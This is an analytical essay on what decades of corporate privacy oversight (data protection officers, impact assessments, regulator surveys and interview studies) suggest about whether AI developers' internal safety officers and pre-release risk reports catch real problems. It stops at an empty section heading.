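# What corporate privacy programs predict for internal AI safety oversight

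## How privacy oversight became a corporate function, and its counterparts at AI companies

A corporate privacy program is the staff, policies, reviews, training and audits by which a company manages personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. It usually centres on a privacy officer, who advises product teams and checks whether the company follows the law. The program normally also includes impact assessments, which are written studies of a system's risks to people, completed before anyone uses it. Some companies also pay an outside firm to check the whole program. The law requires parts of the program in some places, and companies adopted other parts by choice.

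Developers of advanced AI have been building similar internal oversight for safety since about 2023. They appoint safety officers and committees, write risk reports before releasing models, and let outside organisations run tests. These arrangements are too new to have much of a record. Privacy programs go back almost fifty years, and researchers, regulators and courts have examined them, so they are a reasonable place to look for evidence on whether a company can oversee itself.

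### From a German statute to the GDPR

The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection act in 1970, and Germany followed with a federal act in 1977, which required a private company to appoint a data protection officer (DPO) once at least five of its employees worked permanently on the automated processing of personal data. The officer reported directly to the owner or the board and took no instructions on how to apply the law, and the company could not penalise the officer for doing the job. Under this arrangement, companies would monitor themselves through an independent insider, and the state would mostly step in when somebody complained. The EU's 1995 data protection directive let other member states adopt the same approach. Companies normally had to notify a public authority of their data processing, but a country could waive much of that duty for companies that appointed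 an independent officer.

In the United States, companies created the role without a general statute requiring it. AllAdvantage, an internet advertising company, is commonly credited with naming the first chief privacy officer (CPO), in 1999, and IBM named one in 2000. Companies were then under pressure over online tracking, and appointing a senior privacy manager was one way to respond. No general US law protects a CPO who gives unwelcome advice, but a CPO may have a budget, a large staff and the chief executive's permission to delay a launch, which is more than European law gives a DPO.

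Impact assessments began separately, in government. Section 208 of the US E-Government Act of 2002 required federal agencies to complete a privacy impact assessment (PIA) before developing or buying information technology that handles identifiable information. A senior official had to review the assessment, and the agency had to publish it where practicable.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, forced American technology companies to adopt privacy oversight. In 2011 it settled with Google over Buzz, a social network inside Gmail that could expose whom a user emailed most. The settlement was a consent order, which binds a company for years, and it was the first such order to require a comprehensive privacy program. Google also had to obtain an assessment from an outside firm every two years for twenty years. Facebook and Twitter accepted twenty-year orders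 around the same time.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in application since May 2018, then made data protection officers (DPOs) and impact assessments compulsory for many organisations across the bloc, including in many member states that had never required a DPO. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national supervisory authorities that enforce the GDPR. Its *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) cites research by the IAPP, the privacy profession's association, according to which more than 700,000 organisations had registered DPOs by 2023. The number of officers is smaller, since several organisations may share one, and an outside contractor can do the job.

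### What the GDPR asks of companies

Article 37 requires a DPO in three cases. Public authorities need one, except courts acting in their judicial capacity. Organisations also need one if their core activities require regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, or consist of large-scale processing of criminal records or especially sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. The number of employees is not a criterion, so a small company that runs a popular health app probably needs a DPO, while a steelmaker with thousands of employees may not, because processing their data for payroll is not a core activity. The company initially makes this judgement itself.

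Article 38 governs the DPO's position. The company must involve the DPO "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue concerning personal data and must provide resources for the work. It may not instruct the DPO on how to carry out the tasks, or dismiss or penalise the DPO for performing them. The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management and may hold another job in the company as long as it creates no conflict of interest. Article 39 lists the DPO's tasks, which include advising the company on its obligations, monitoring whether it meets them, advising on impact assessments when asked, and cooperating with the supervisory authority.

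These articles don't let the DPO stop a product. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines on DPOs that the officer's autonomy brings no decision-making power beyond the tasks in Article 39. They recommended, as good practice, that a company record its reasons for overriding its DPO. A DPO whom managers ignore can take the objection to the top of the company and consult the supervisory authority, but the company still makes the decision and bears the legal liability.

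A DPO arguably could not hold a veto and remain independent. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German firm X-FAB Dresden, that a DPO has a conflict of interest if their other duties at the company involve determining the purposes and means of data processing. The reasoning is that nobody can monitor their own decisions impartially. A DPO who could approve or block each product would be close to that position. European law therefore gives DPOs good access and strong protection, but as advisers they have an effect only if someone else acts on their advice.

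Article 35 deals with the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the GDPR's version of the PIA. A company must carry one out before it starts any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article names three examples:

- systematic and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people;
- large-scale processing of sensitive data or criminal records;
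- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public place, for instance with cameras.

National authorities publish lists of further cases that require a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The DPIA must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate to its purpose, assess the risks to people, and set out measures against them. The company must seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, but the company writes the DPIA, and in practice the team that wants to launch the system often does the writing.

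If a high risk would remain despite the planned measures, Article 36 requires the company to consult the supervisory authority before it goes ahead. The authority normally has up to eight weeks to give written advice and can prohibit the processing. This is the only point in the procedure where someone with the power to block the plan sees it, but the authority only hears of the plan if the company concludes that its own safeguards are inadequate. The GDPR does not require companies to publish DPIAs, so outsiders can rarely check that conclusion.

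### The rules in December 2026

Both the EU and Germany are reconsidering parts of this system. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU data laws. The proposal does not amend the GDPR's articles on DPOs, but it would change the rules on DPIAs. According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, the EDPB would draw up lists of the kinds of processing that do and do not need a DPIA, and a template and method for carrying one out.

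EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, a February 2026 statement issued jointly with the supervisor of the EU's own institutions, calls the common templates and lists positive but criticizes the Commission's plan to narrow the definition of personal data. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) warned that wider exemptions could "shift risk assessment disproportionately towards internal, controller-led processes" ("controller" is the GDPR's word for whoever decides why and how to use the data). Which view is right depends largely on what the lists exempt, and they do not exist yet. Exempting routine customer records would do little harm, but if an exempted type of processing later turned out to be harmful, the company would have skipped the assessment that might have caught the problem.

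A second change would reduce the number of data breaches that companies must report. They must now report a personal data breach to the authority within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. Under the proposal, they would have 96 hours and would report only breaches likely to cause a high risk. EDRi's *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026) objects that authorities would receive far fewer reports and that oversight would weaken. The EDPB supported the change, saying it would reduce the burden on companies without weakening people's protection. Even if the EDPB is right about protection, there would be fewer breach reports, which are among the few signs outsiders have of how well a privacy program works.

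None of this is law yet. The member states settled their negotiating position in October, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations on a final text can only begin after that. Two of its committees share responsibility for the file. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy campaign group noyb, covers more than 1,000 amendments that members have tabled to the privacy provisions.

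German law requires a DPO in more cases than the GDPR does. A company needs one if at least 20 people there constantly work on automated processing of personal data or, regardless of size, if any of its processing requires a DPIA. A draft bill from the interior ministry, dated 27 November 2026, would abolish both triggers from 1 January 2028 and leave only the GDPR's criteria. *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), on the German law blog de lege data, notes that the change is in a bill on administrative procedure and that the ministry's announcement of the bill did not mention it. The post's main point is that companies would no longer need a DPO but would keep every other obligation, including DPIAs and breach reports. It predicts that many will wrongly conclude that without a DPO they have no data protection duties. A small company could then have to write a DPIA with no independent person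 to advise on it. The cabinet and parliament would still have to pass the bill.

The German cabinet has meanwhile agreed, on 2 December, on the outline of a reform that would move supervision of business from the 16 states to the federal commissioner. Dachwitz published the outline in *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten* (2026) and noted that it gives no figure for the extra staff. The state authorities had estimated that the federal office would have to grow from 430 posts to about 900, while the federal commissioner at the time had estimated that it would need between the high tens and the low hundreds of extra posts. Complaints already leave the authorities little time for inspections on their own initiative. If both plans went through without the new posts, Germany would have fewer people overseeing privacy inside companies and no additional supervisors outside them,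 which is hard to reconcile with the bargain of 1977.

### The AI counterparts

An AI developer's nearest equivalent to the data protection officer (DPO) is a person or committee that assesses a model's risks and advises on or decides whether the company trains, uses or releases it. Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in 2023, and OpenAI set up a Safety Advisory Group the same year. Both come from frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

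| Privacy structure | AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, who advises and monitors | Safety officer or safety committee, which advises on or decides a model's release | EU law protects the DPO's independence. The AI role rests mainly on the company's own policy, which the company can rewrite. |
| DPIA, written before processing starts | Risk report, written before a model's release | A DPIA concerns the people whose data the company uses and usually stays in-house. A risk report concerns anyone the model might harm, and developers often publish a version. |
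| Outside assessor, who reports on whether the privacy program works | Outside evaluator, who tests the model or reviews the company's risk report | The assessor mostly examines procedures and the evaluator mostly examines the product. Both depend on the company for access. |

The first row makes the AI side look slightly stronger than it is. An AI safety officer's legal position resembles that of an American CPO more than that of a European DPO, because the company defines the job and can end it. But the company can also give its safety officer the power to block releases, which no DPO has. Evidence on DPOs is therefore most useful for predicting what legal independence achieves without power, while evidence on CPOs is more useful for predicting what an officer achieves with management's backing but no legal protection.

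The second pair, the DPIA and the pre-release risk report, differs in timing. A company should write a DPIA when the system may still be a design on paper and can be cheap to change. A pre-release risk report describes a model that the developer has already paid to train. By then the developer is presumably under more pressure to find the risks acceptable, although companies probably also write plenty of DPIAs late enough to be under the same pressure.

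### What it means to catch a real problem

The question here is whether internal oversight catches real problems, because whether it "works" is too vague to test. Catching a problem takes three steps.

1. Someone notices the problem. A member of staff or an outside checker identifies a specific way in which the product would harm people or break the law. A line in a form that rates "unauthorised access" as a medium risk does not qualify.
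2. The problem reaches a person with power, meaning someone who can delay the launch, change the design or pay for a fix.
3. The product or the decision changes. The company collects less data, alters a default setting, adds a safeguard, or postpones or drops the release.

Suppose a company is about to launch a running app with a public map of its users' routes. An engineer sees that the routes begin and end at people's front doors. If she mentions it only to a colleague, the first step has succeeded and the second has failed. If the DPO takes it to the head of product, who thanks the DPO and launches the map unchanged, the third step has failed. The company has caught the problem only if it hides the ends of each route or drops the map. A manager may sometimes be right to accept a risk, but then the dispute is over whether the problem was serious, and a signed form accepting the risk does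 not settle that.

Let *p*₁ be the share of serious problems that someone notices, *p*₂ the share of those that reach a person with power, and *p*₃ the share of those that lead to a change. The share of all serious problems that lead to a change is then *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃. With invented values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, this is 28%. Perfect detection would raise it only to 35%, while increasing *p*₃ from 0.5 to 0.7 would raise it to about 39%. Better detection helps, but a company that spends its whole budget on it may be working on the wrong step.

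The GDPR supports these three steps unevenly. The DPIA and the DPO's monitoring support the first step, and the DPO's early involvement and direct reporting line to top management support the second. For the third, the GDPR relies on the company's fear of liability, the rare prior consultation, and any action the supervisory authority takes afterwards.

Failures of oversight become public through leaks, lawsuits and fines, while a design corrected internally leaves at most a note in a company's files. Some of the benefit may leave no record at all, because engineers who expect a review drop their worst ideas beforehand. Companies also have a strong incentive to credit their programs with changes they would have made anyway. A count of public scandals will therefore make oversight look less effective than it is, while companies' own accounts will exaggerate its benefits.

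### Symbolic and substantive compliance

Sociologists of law distinguish between symbolic and substantive compliance. Symbolic compliance means having the visible structures of compliance without the conduct they are meant to produce. Substantive compliance changes what the company builds, collects or releases. The distinction owes much to the American sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how employers responded to civil rights law by setting up equal opportunity offices and grievance procedures, and whether those offices changed how employers treated people.

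A company can comply symbolically in good faith. It can appoint a DPO, publish the contact details and train every employee each year, yet go on collecting exactly the same data as before. It may still satisfy many of the law's formal requirements. The 700,000 organisations with registered DPOs are evidence that these structures are widespread, but that number is compatible with either symbolic or substantive compliance.

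The same privacy program can be substantive for a product whose manager takes privacy seriously and symbolic for another product, so the two terms don't sort companies neatly into good and bad. Programs also change. A symbolic program can gain real influence when a determined officer takes it over, and a substantive one can become symbolic when the company cuts the officer's staff but keeps the title.

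It usually takes more than the paperwork to tell symbolic compliance from substantive compliance, though dates help. A DPIA completed after launch is close to conclusive evidence of symbolic compliance, at least for that product. One completed before launch, whose objections led to design changes, is good evidence of substantive compliance. A careful assessment that is finished on time but recommends what the team was already going to do is harder to classify, and probably common.

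## Interviews inside companies and the two theories they support

To learn what privacy paperwork doesn't show, researchers on two projects extensively interviewed the people who produce it. The projects reached nearly opposite conclusions. In one, interviews with leading privacy officers suggested that a good officer can change how a company makes decisions. In the other, interviews that included engineers suggested that privacy staff, however sincere, rarely change what a company builds. Both projects start from the fact that privacy law is vague, but they differ on whether this helps the privacy officer or the company's managers.

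### Privacy officers whom their peers admired

*Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2011) presented the first study in fifteen years of how American companies manage privacy. The previous study, published by the management scholar H. Jeff Smith in 1994, covered seven companies and found that executives mostly ignored privacy and left it to mid-level managers. One of those managers admitted that they didn't usually know the right answer and would "just try something."

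Bamberger and Mulligan, in *Privacy in Europe* (2013), added interviews from Germany, France and Spain, and their 2015 book, *Privacy on the Ground*, added the United Kingdom. By 2013 they had conducted more than sixty interviews, and a first interview typically lasted about two hours. They found their subjects by asking academics, lawyers, regulators, campaigners and journalists to name leading privacy officers. They also interviewed regulators and outside lawyers, read organisation charts and internal procedures, and talked to managers and engineers who had to carry out the officers' policies. Most of the companies were large. Bamberger and Mulligan wanted to know what the most respected programs looked like, and they state that their findings do not describe companies in general.

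The leading American companies were very different from Smith's. Their privacy officers often sat in senior management and had staff across the company. One company had 20 people who worked only on privacy and 300 more who handled it inside the business units. Junior staff in the units spotted issues and passed them up, while more senior staff wrote their unit's rules. The privacy officers held business managers responsible for following those rules and could call for an audit if a unit seemed to be failing. They also spent about half their time outside the company, with officials, campaigners and other privacy officers. One recalled that the bosses had asked for "a wonderful privacy program" and let the officer work out what that meant.

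The German leaders described much the same arrangements, which surprised Bamberger and Mulligan because German and American privacy law differ so much. Every German officer they interviewed dealt regularly with the board, and one trained each board member in person for an hour. At one company, the privacy office had made its approval part of the existing procedure for funding new software, and told project teams that "you get your money only if you get our approval." This is close to a veto, which the law does not give data protection officers (DPOs). The officer thought privacy staff could hardly have set up such a control on their own. At another company, though, the officer said managers remained "relatively free" to decide against the privacy office's recommendations.

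France and Spain were different, although all three European countries were then applying the same 1995 directive. The Spanish officers had smaller staffs and weaker links to the board. They worked under one of the strictest privacy laws in the EU, and their main concern was avoiding the large fines the regulator could impose. Several thought full compliance was impossible. One said companies with ten million customers expected to pay fines regularly, "like a tax." Spanish technology companies were a partial exception, because their officers were trying to work with product teams and borrowed methods from colleagues abroad.

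The French regulator, the CNIL, gave companies very detailed instructions, sometimes listing the individual items of data they could hold, such as a person's first name or gender. Most of the French privacy officers had no more than one or two people working full-time on privacy, and more than half did the job part-time themselves. One described the early days as being "alone in the desert", with no clients and no boss. These were the French officers with the best reputations, so the typical French company presumably did less.

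### How an inside officer gains leverage

Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the pattern to who has to work out what the law requires. When a regulator issues a detailed list, it supplies the expertise and the company mainly needs somebody to follow the list, whereas a company under an open-ended duty has to find the expertise itself. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, polices "unfair or deceptive" practices, and a company can't look up in advance whether customers will find a new product unfair. Executives who can't judge this themselves have a reason to hire someone who can and to listen to that person's advice.

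The second part of the explanation is an active regulator, because an open-ended duty has little force unless someone enforces it. The FTC held public workshops, published reports and brought cases against companies that had technically disclosed what they were doing. German authorities had weaker powers and mostly gave advice, but some privacy officers met with them several times a year. An officer who knows the authority well can tell a product manager how it is likely to react, and the manager has no easy way to check.

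The third part is public scandal. By then, 45 American states had laws requiring companies to tell people about security breaches, and lapses that had once gone unnoticed became news. German companies had to report breaches too, and word spread quickly through their works councils, the elected employee bodies that can block a system for monitoring staff. German privacy officers whose companies had been through a scandal said they got more staff and authority afterwards.

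Finally, privacy officers had a professional network in the IAPP, which had over 12,000 members by 2012. Its conferences and training let officers learn what admired companies were doing and use that as an argument inside their own companies. One American officer said that a request for half a million dollars for research would fail, and that information shared by companies with better programs took the place of that research.

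Together, these conditions let an officer tell the head of product that the regulator will probably object, that the newspapers will report it, and that a competitor has already found a better way. Most of the officer's power therefore comes from outside the company. This explains why German officers could report gaining much of their influence only in the few years before the interviews. Their legal status can't explain that gain, because German law had required independent DPOs since 1977 and the requirement hadn't changed. Spain shows that large fines are not enough either. Spanish companies took the fines seriously but responded mostly with legal paperwork, because they saw the complaints that led to the fines as opportunistic and the rules as impossible to satisfy.

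The explanation is plausible, but comparing four countries cannot establish it, because they differ in many ways besides how open-ended their rules are. German privacy law is also fairly detailed. Works councils might account for much of the German result, in which case it would reflect employees' power rather than vague law.

A more serious problem is that Bamberger and Mulligan ranked countries by how senior the privacy officer was and how thoroughly the company had built privacy into its procedures. They did not measure whether German and American products collected less data or treated people better. They reasonably argue, citing research on organisations, that such structures lead to better decisions. But a company whose compliance was symbolic would also have a senior officer, a training course and a review procedure.

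### Waldman's engineers, lawyers and vendors

In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the American law professor Ari Waldman asked why people's privacy seemed to be shrinking while privacy laws multiplied. He interviewed privacy professionals, company lawyers and vendors of compliance software, and watched product demonstrations and industry webinars. He also drew on twenty months of interviews with engineers and others involved in design. He had found the first of these people through contacts, then recruited more at engineering conferences and through mailing lists to make the group less one-sided. In *Industry Unbound* (2021), Waldman reported on nearly four years of fieldwork in all, which included observing design work and reviewing companies' internal procedures.

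Many of the engineers had a narrower idea of privacy than the officers, who talked about keeping customers' trust. The engineers talked about the choices a product offered its users. They often settled privacy questions case by case and put speed and efficiency first. A former Google employee remembered a manager reporting that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead." Another former Google engineer, who had also worked at Microsoft, had the impression that the privacy team did not want to get in the way: "Nobody wants to stop creativity."

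Most of the privacy staff Waldman met sincerely wanted to protect people, and he rejects the conclusion that they were there for show. In his account, their managers limited what they could achieve by moving money away from privacy work, placing its advocates low in the hierarchy and keeping their department apart from the people who design products. The staff then spent their days on narrow tasks, such as wording a notice or completing a report that a vendor's software had partly filled in, and eventually came to think that this was what protecting privacy meant. If he is right, outsiders can infer very little about a privacy officer's effect from the officer's evident commitment.

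### Legal endogeneity, stage by stage

Waldman takes his theory from Lauren Edelman, the sociologist whose work on employers underlies the idea of symbolic compliance. Her theory of legal endogeneity describes how companies' own compliance structures come to define what regulators and courts accept as compliance. The law is "endogenous", or arising from within, because its content comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to control.

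Edelman developed the theory from the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without defining it. Personnel managers and lawyers treated the ban largely as a lawsuit risk, and companies adopted policies and grievance procedures to reduce it. Courts began to mention these procedures in their judgments, then treated them as evidence of fair treatment, and in some cases accepted their existence alone as sufficient. In 1998 the Supreme Court allowed an employer to defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use its procedures. A company could now benefit in court from a procedure it had designed itself, whether or not the procedure had reduced harassment.

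In privacy the process also starts with vague law. The GDPR requires data protection "by design and by default," and scholars disagree widely about what that means for a product. The FTC expects companies to give "adequate" notice of what they do with data. It found Sears's notice inadequate because the retailer described its tracking software deep in a long licence agreement, but it has never defined "adequate." The FTC was bringing only about ten privacy cases a year, so lawyers had few decisions to learn from. Waldman argues that companies can use the years before a court rules to establish their own reading of the law.

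Next, professionals inside the company frame the law as a risk to the company. The privacy lawyers and officers whom Waldman interviewed at two conferences all knew that the GDPR concerns risks to users. But one, a deputy general counsel, said that many programs he had seen focused on the company's own risks, such as fines, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. The two kinds of risk can differ greatly. If a running app reveals where its users live, a user with a violent former partner faces grave danger, while the company may face only a small chance of a lawsuit. An impact assessment that rates the risk to the company can therefore accurately rate it as low.

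Companies then create symbols of compliance, by which Edelman means structures that look legitimate because they resemble familiar legal forms. Privacy policies are the most common example. Laws require them so that people can find out what happens to their data, but Waldman cites an estimate that an average user would need 244 hours a year to read the policy of every website they visited. Training courses, checklists and paper trails can also become symbols, and some vendors sell templates from which a company can assemble much of a privacy program. These tools may help a conscientious team remember its duties, so the existence of a checklist doesn't show whether compliance is real or symbolic. A checklist becomes merely symbolic when the company requires nothing more than completing it.

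At the fourth stage, managers inside the company decide what the law requires in practice. One of the clearest examples comes from Bamberger and Mulligan's interviews in Spain. A company there had a dashboard with a "thermometer" that matched its business processes to the articles of data protection law. It stood at 82%, which the officer considered pretty good, and the company was accepting the remaining 18% as risk. The legislature presumably meant the whole law to be binding, but the company had turned its legal duties into a management target and decided for itself how far short it could fall.

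Finally, regulators, courts or legislators defer to the symbols. Waldman's later article *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* reviews more than fifty recent proposals for comprehensive privacy laws in Congress and the American states. Most combined individual rights, such as access to one's data, with duties to run internal compliance procedures. Waldman argues that legislators were writing into law what companies already did because, after years of seeing companies appoint privacy officers and complete assessments, everyone had come to think of these activities as privacy law itself.

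The evidence for this last stage is weaker than for the others. The bills may resemble each other because legislators copied the GDPR, or because they believed that internal procedures work. Requiring an impact assessment is also different from treating one as proof that a product is harmless. The GDPR requires authorities to consider a company's protective measures when setting a fine, but having a privacy program does not excuse a violation. Waldman himself wrote in 2020 that the process was incomplete in privacy law and that regulators could still reverse it.

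### Where the two accounts conflict

The choice of interviewees explains part of the disagreement. Bamberger and Mulligan deliberately looked for the best programs, so their study would have excluded a company with a nominal privacy officer and no interest in privacy. Waldman did not choose engineers based on the reputation of their companies' programs. If only a small minority of companies have effective programs, both accounts could be accurate. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the engineers quoted above had worked at Google, and one of them at Microsoft too, and neither company lacked privacy staff or money. One of the American officers had named Microsoft among the companies with the best programs. A few former employees can't settle what happened at companies of that size, but they do show that a large program can impress privacy officers without impressing engineers.

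The interviews also come from different years. Bamberger and Mulligan finished theirs in 2012, and Waldman did his between 2016 and 2019, where he gives dates. In the meantime the EU had adopted the GDPR, which requires much more documentation, and a market had developed for compliance software to produce it. Bamberger and Mulligan's own theory would predict more box-ticking after such a change. But the two former Google employees spoke to Waldman in 2016, two years before the GDPR applied, so it can hardly have caused what they described.

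More recent evidence from AI products is closer to Waldman's account. In *"I Don't Know If We're Doing Good. I Don't Know If We're Doing Bad"* (2024), Hao-Ping Lee, Lan Gao and colleagues interviewed 35 people who develop consumer AI products. Existing regulations and company policies largely determined the developers' privacy work, and the developers had little motivation to go beyond the minimum. Few knew of the privacy risks researchers had identified as specific to AI, and their tools generally did not help with those risks. This is a problem for any review based on a list of known issues, since a team can complete every item and still miss a danger that isn't on it.

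An interviewee's position in the company also affects their account. A privacy officer knows about the meetings with the board and the projects that the office changed, but not about the features that teams launched without telling the office. An engineer knows one product well but may not know that a company-wide rule, which the privacy officer fought for two years earlier, had already excluded the worst design. Officers are therefore likely to overestimate their influence, and engineers are likely to underestimate it. But engineers work closer to the outcome that matters most, which is whether the product changes.

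Some of the disagreement is about how to interpret the same facts. Bamberger and Mulligan consider it a success when a company makes privacy part of its risk management, because the privacy officer then gains access to auditors, budgets and the board. Waldman sees the same step as the point where the company starts protecting itself instead of its users, though he concedes that the threat of a fine of up to 4% of global revenue gets executives' attention. Who is right about a given company depends on how closely the risks to the company match the risks to its users. They match closely when a regulator, a works council or the press is likely to notice harm to users and hold the company accountable. Otherwise, a risk department can manage the company's own risks perfectly and still leave users exposed.

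The same reasoning applies to vague law, which gives power to whoever interprets it. Inside a company, that is usually someone whose salary depends on the managers. If outsiders regularly contest the company's interpretation, managers need an expert who understands what the outsiders will accept. Otherwise, managers can adopt whichever interpretation is cheapest. Bamberger and Mulligan come close to saying this when they argue that companies invest most in privacy where other groups can constantly challenge their choices. The two theories then mostly describe different conditions, and much of the remaining dispute is about how strong the outside pressure was. Bamberger and Mulligan describe the FTC as an activist regulator that kept companies uncertain, while *Privacy, Practice, and Performance* describes an agency that consults industry and settles almost all its cases.

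### What interviews cannot show

These sixty interviews with admired privacy officers and their regulators don't show what share of serious problems anyone noticed, or what share of the noticed problems led to a change. They also can't establish which changes a company would have made anyway, even when an officer sincerely remembers persuading a team.

People also tend to give answers that make them look good. To guard against this, Waldman checked his interviews against webinars, blogs and trade journals. Those sources help to show how the profession talks about privacy when no researcher is asking, but not what companies released. Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, though some may have left with a grudge.

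A better test would follow a sample of products from the first privacy review to release, recording every objection and what happened to it. Neither project did this. Bamberger and Mulligan's separate study of American government agencies came closer by comparing how two agencies handled impact assessments for the same technology.

### What each theory predicts

Both theories lead to predictions that outsiders could check for any internal oversight role, including a safety officer at an AI company. In the table, "leverage" means Bamberger and Mulligan's account, and "endogeneity" means the theory Waldman takes from Edelman.

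| What to observe | Leverage | Endogeneity |
|---|---|---|
| Results of reviews | Some objections delay a launch or change a design. | Almost every review ends in approval, with the product unchanged. |
| What engineers report | They can name a design that changed because of a review. | They describe a form to complete, even where the officer describes real influence. |
| After a public scandal | The officer gains staff and authority, and later products differ. | The company adds policies, training and job titles, and later products are much the same. |
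| After outside pressure fades | Managers overrule the officer more often. | Managers' decisions change little, because the officer had little effect before. |
| After a precise limit replaces a vague duty | The company relies less on its own experts and does only what the limit requires. | Managers have less room to reinterpret the law, so people get better protection. |
| How regulators judge the company | They question particular decisions and their results. | They accept the existence of the program as evidence of compliance. |

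The table leaves out the number of staff, the officer's title and the length of the reports because a program could be large and well documented under either theory. A high approval rate is also ambiguous, since reviewers may approve whatever they are given, or teams that expect a tough review may fix their designs beforehand. An investigator would need early drafts of the design as well as the final review to distinguish the two.

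The theories' advice differs most in the fifth row. Suppose a law replaces a general duty to release only safe AI models with a ban on releasing any model that fails a particular test. On the leverage theory, the company's safety experts may lose influence over dangers that the test does not cover. On the endogeneity theory, managers can no longer decide what "safe" means. Both could happen at once, and the ban's value would then depend on how many of the serious dangers the test detects.

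## Surveys of data protection officers

A few dozen interviews can explain how privacy officers gain or lose influence, but surveys of thousands of people are better suited to showing how often each happens. Since 2023, regulators, a campaign group and the privacy profession's associations have surveyed data protection officers (DPOs) in Europe, with conflicting results. The regulators found that most DPOs were in a fairly good position to do their job, but most of the privacy professionals who answered the campaign group's survey thought an inspector would find significant violations at an average company.

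### The regulators' inquiry

In 2023, 25 supervisory authorities examined the position of data protection officers (DPOs), nearly all of them using a common questionnaire. They contacted 61,962 organisations and DPOs and received 17,490 replies, 15,108 from organisations and only 2,382 from DPOs. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) published the results in January 2024 as *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers*. Most of the percentages in the report are medians, meaning the result for the middle-ranked country. This prevents one authority with 10,257 replies from dominating the results, but gives an authority with ten replies the same weight.

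In the median country, 46% of DPOs worked full-time and 34% served several organisations. Even the full-time DPOs may not have spent all their hours on the role. The authorities also asked what share of their working hours full-time DPOs could spend on DPO tasks, and on average only 22% of the DPOs who replied chose the top answer, more than 90%.

The GDPR doesn't say how often a DPO must report to top management. The most common answer was once or twice a year (46%). On average, 17% of respondents said that nobody expected the DPO to report to top management at all, and in four countries the figure was 30% or more. An annual report can summarise a year's work, but to stop a product that launches next month, the DPO would also need to be able to reach the board between reports.

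In the median country, 23% of organisations said they consulted the DPO on data protection issues every time, and 54% said they followed the DPO's opinions "very well". Only 35% always recorded their reasons for departing from the advice, a practice the authorities had recommended in 2017. And 14% said the DPO received instructions on how to do the job, which the GDPR forbids.

Depending on the country, between zero and 4.35% of respondents said that a DPO had been dismissed or penalised for doing the job. These low rates are only partly reassuring, because most of the replies came from organisations, which would have had to report their own retaliation. A dismissed DPO also can't answer a questionnaire sent to current DPOs, and a DPO who never challenges anyone gives managers no reason to retaliate.

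The EDPB called the overall results "encouraging". Its press release, *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), said that most of "the DPOs interrogated" had the skills, resources and information they needed, and that organisations followed their opinions quite well. It added that too many DPOs were still not in this position. But 86% of the replies came from organisations, so employers or clients gave most of the answers that the press release attributes to DPOs.

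The authorities knew that organisations might overstate their compliance. Only 12 of the 15,108 organisations said they had failed to appoint a DPO when the law required one, and the EDPB considered it highly unlikely that this was the true extent of the problem. In Ireland alone, the authority had identified 77 public bodies in 2020 that might be breaking the rules on DPOs. The inquiry's favourable figures are therefore probably too high, but the unfavourable ones are more useful because an organisation has little reason to falsely report a breach to its regulator.

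### DPOs who check their own work

The clearest of these admissions concern conflicts of interest. In the median country, 33% of respondents said that the DPO drafted or carried out data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), which the DPO also has to monitor. Suppose the DPO of a company with a running app writes the DPIA for its public map of routes and concludes that the map is safe, overlooking that the routes begin at people's homes. There is then no independent DPO to catch the mistake.

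A median of 17% said that the DPO took part in decisions on how to process personal data. The X-FAB Dresden judgment forbids a DPO to hold this kind of duty. X-FAB's DPO also chaired its works council. In December 2017 the company dismissed the officer from the DPO post at the request of the data protection authority in the state of Thuringia, and the officer sued. The EU's Court of Justice left national courts to decide each case on its facts, including the company's structure and internal policies. Germany's Federal Labour Court then ruled in June 2023 that chairing a works council is typically incompatible with being the DPO, because the council decides which personal data to demand from the employer and how to use them.

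Under the Court of Justice's test, a DPO who helps decide what data the company collects almost certainly has a conflict of interest. Drafting a DPIA is less clear-cut. A DPO who writes up a design that the product team has already chosen hasn't made any of the design decisions, but will still find it awkward to criticise the document later. A DPO who also chooses the safeguards is much closer to the conflict the court described.

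The problem is probably more common than the medians suggest. The EDPB's *Appendix 1.2* (2024) contains the national reports. In Belgium, the authority wrote to every DPO registered with it. Half of the respondents said that the DPO drafted or carried out DPIAs, 19% that the DPO took part in decisions on processing, and 25% that the DPO was responsible for making the processing lawful, which is the company's own duty. Forty-seven percent said the DPO lacked resources. In Austria, the authority questioned eleven banks, received every answer from the bank instead of its DPO, and found no significant problems. Austrian banks may well have excellent DPOs, since banks are used to close supervision, but the finding rests on the banks' answers alone.

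Small organisations often create these conflicts for practical reasons. If the DPO is the only person who understands data protection law, they will end up writing the DPIA, answering customers' requests and negotiating contracts. Forbidding the DPO to do this work would protect their independence, but someone less competent might then do it. Larger companies don't have this excuse, because they can afford to have one person write the DPIA and another check it.

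### Pressure from colleagues and the effect of fines

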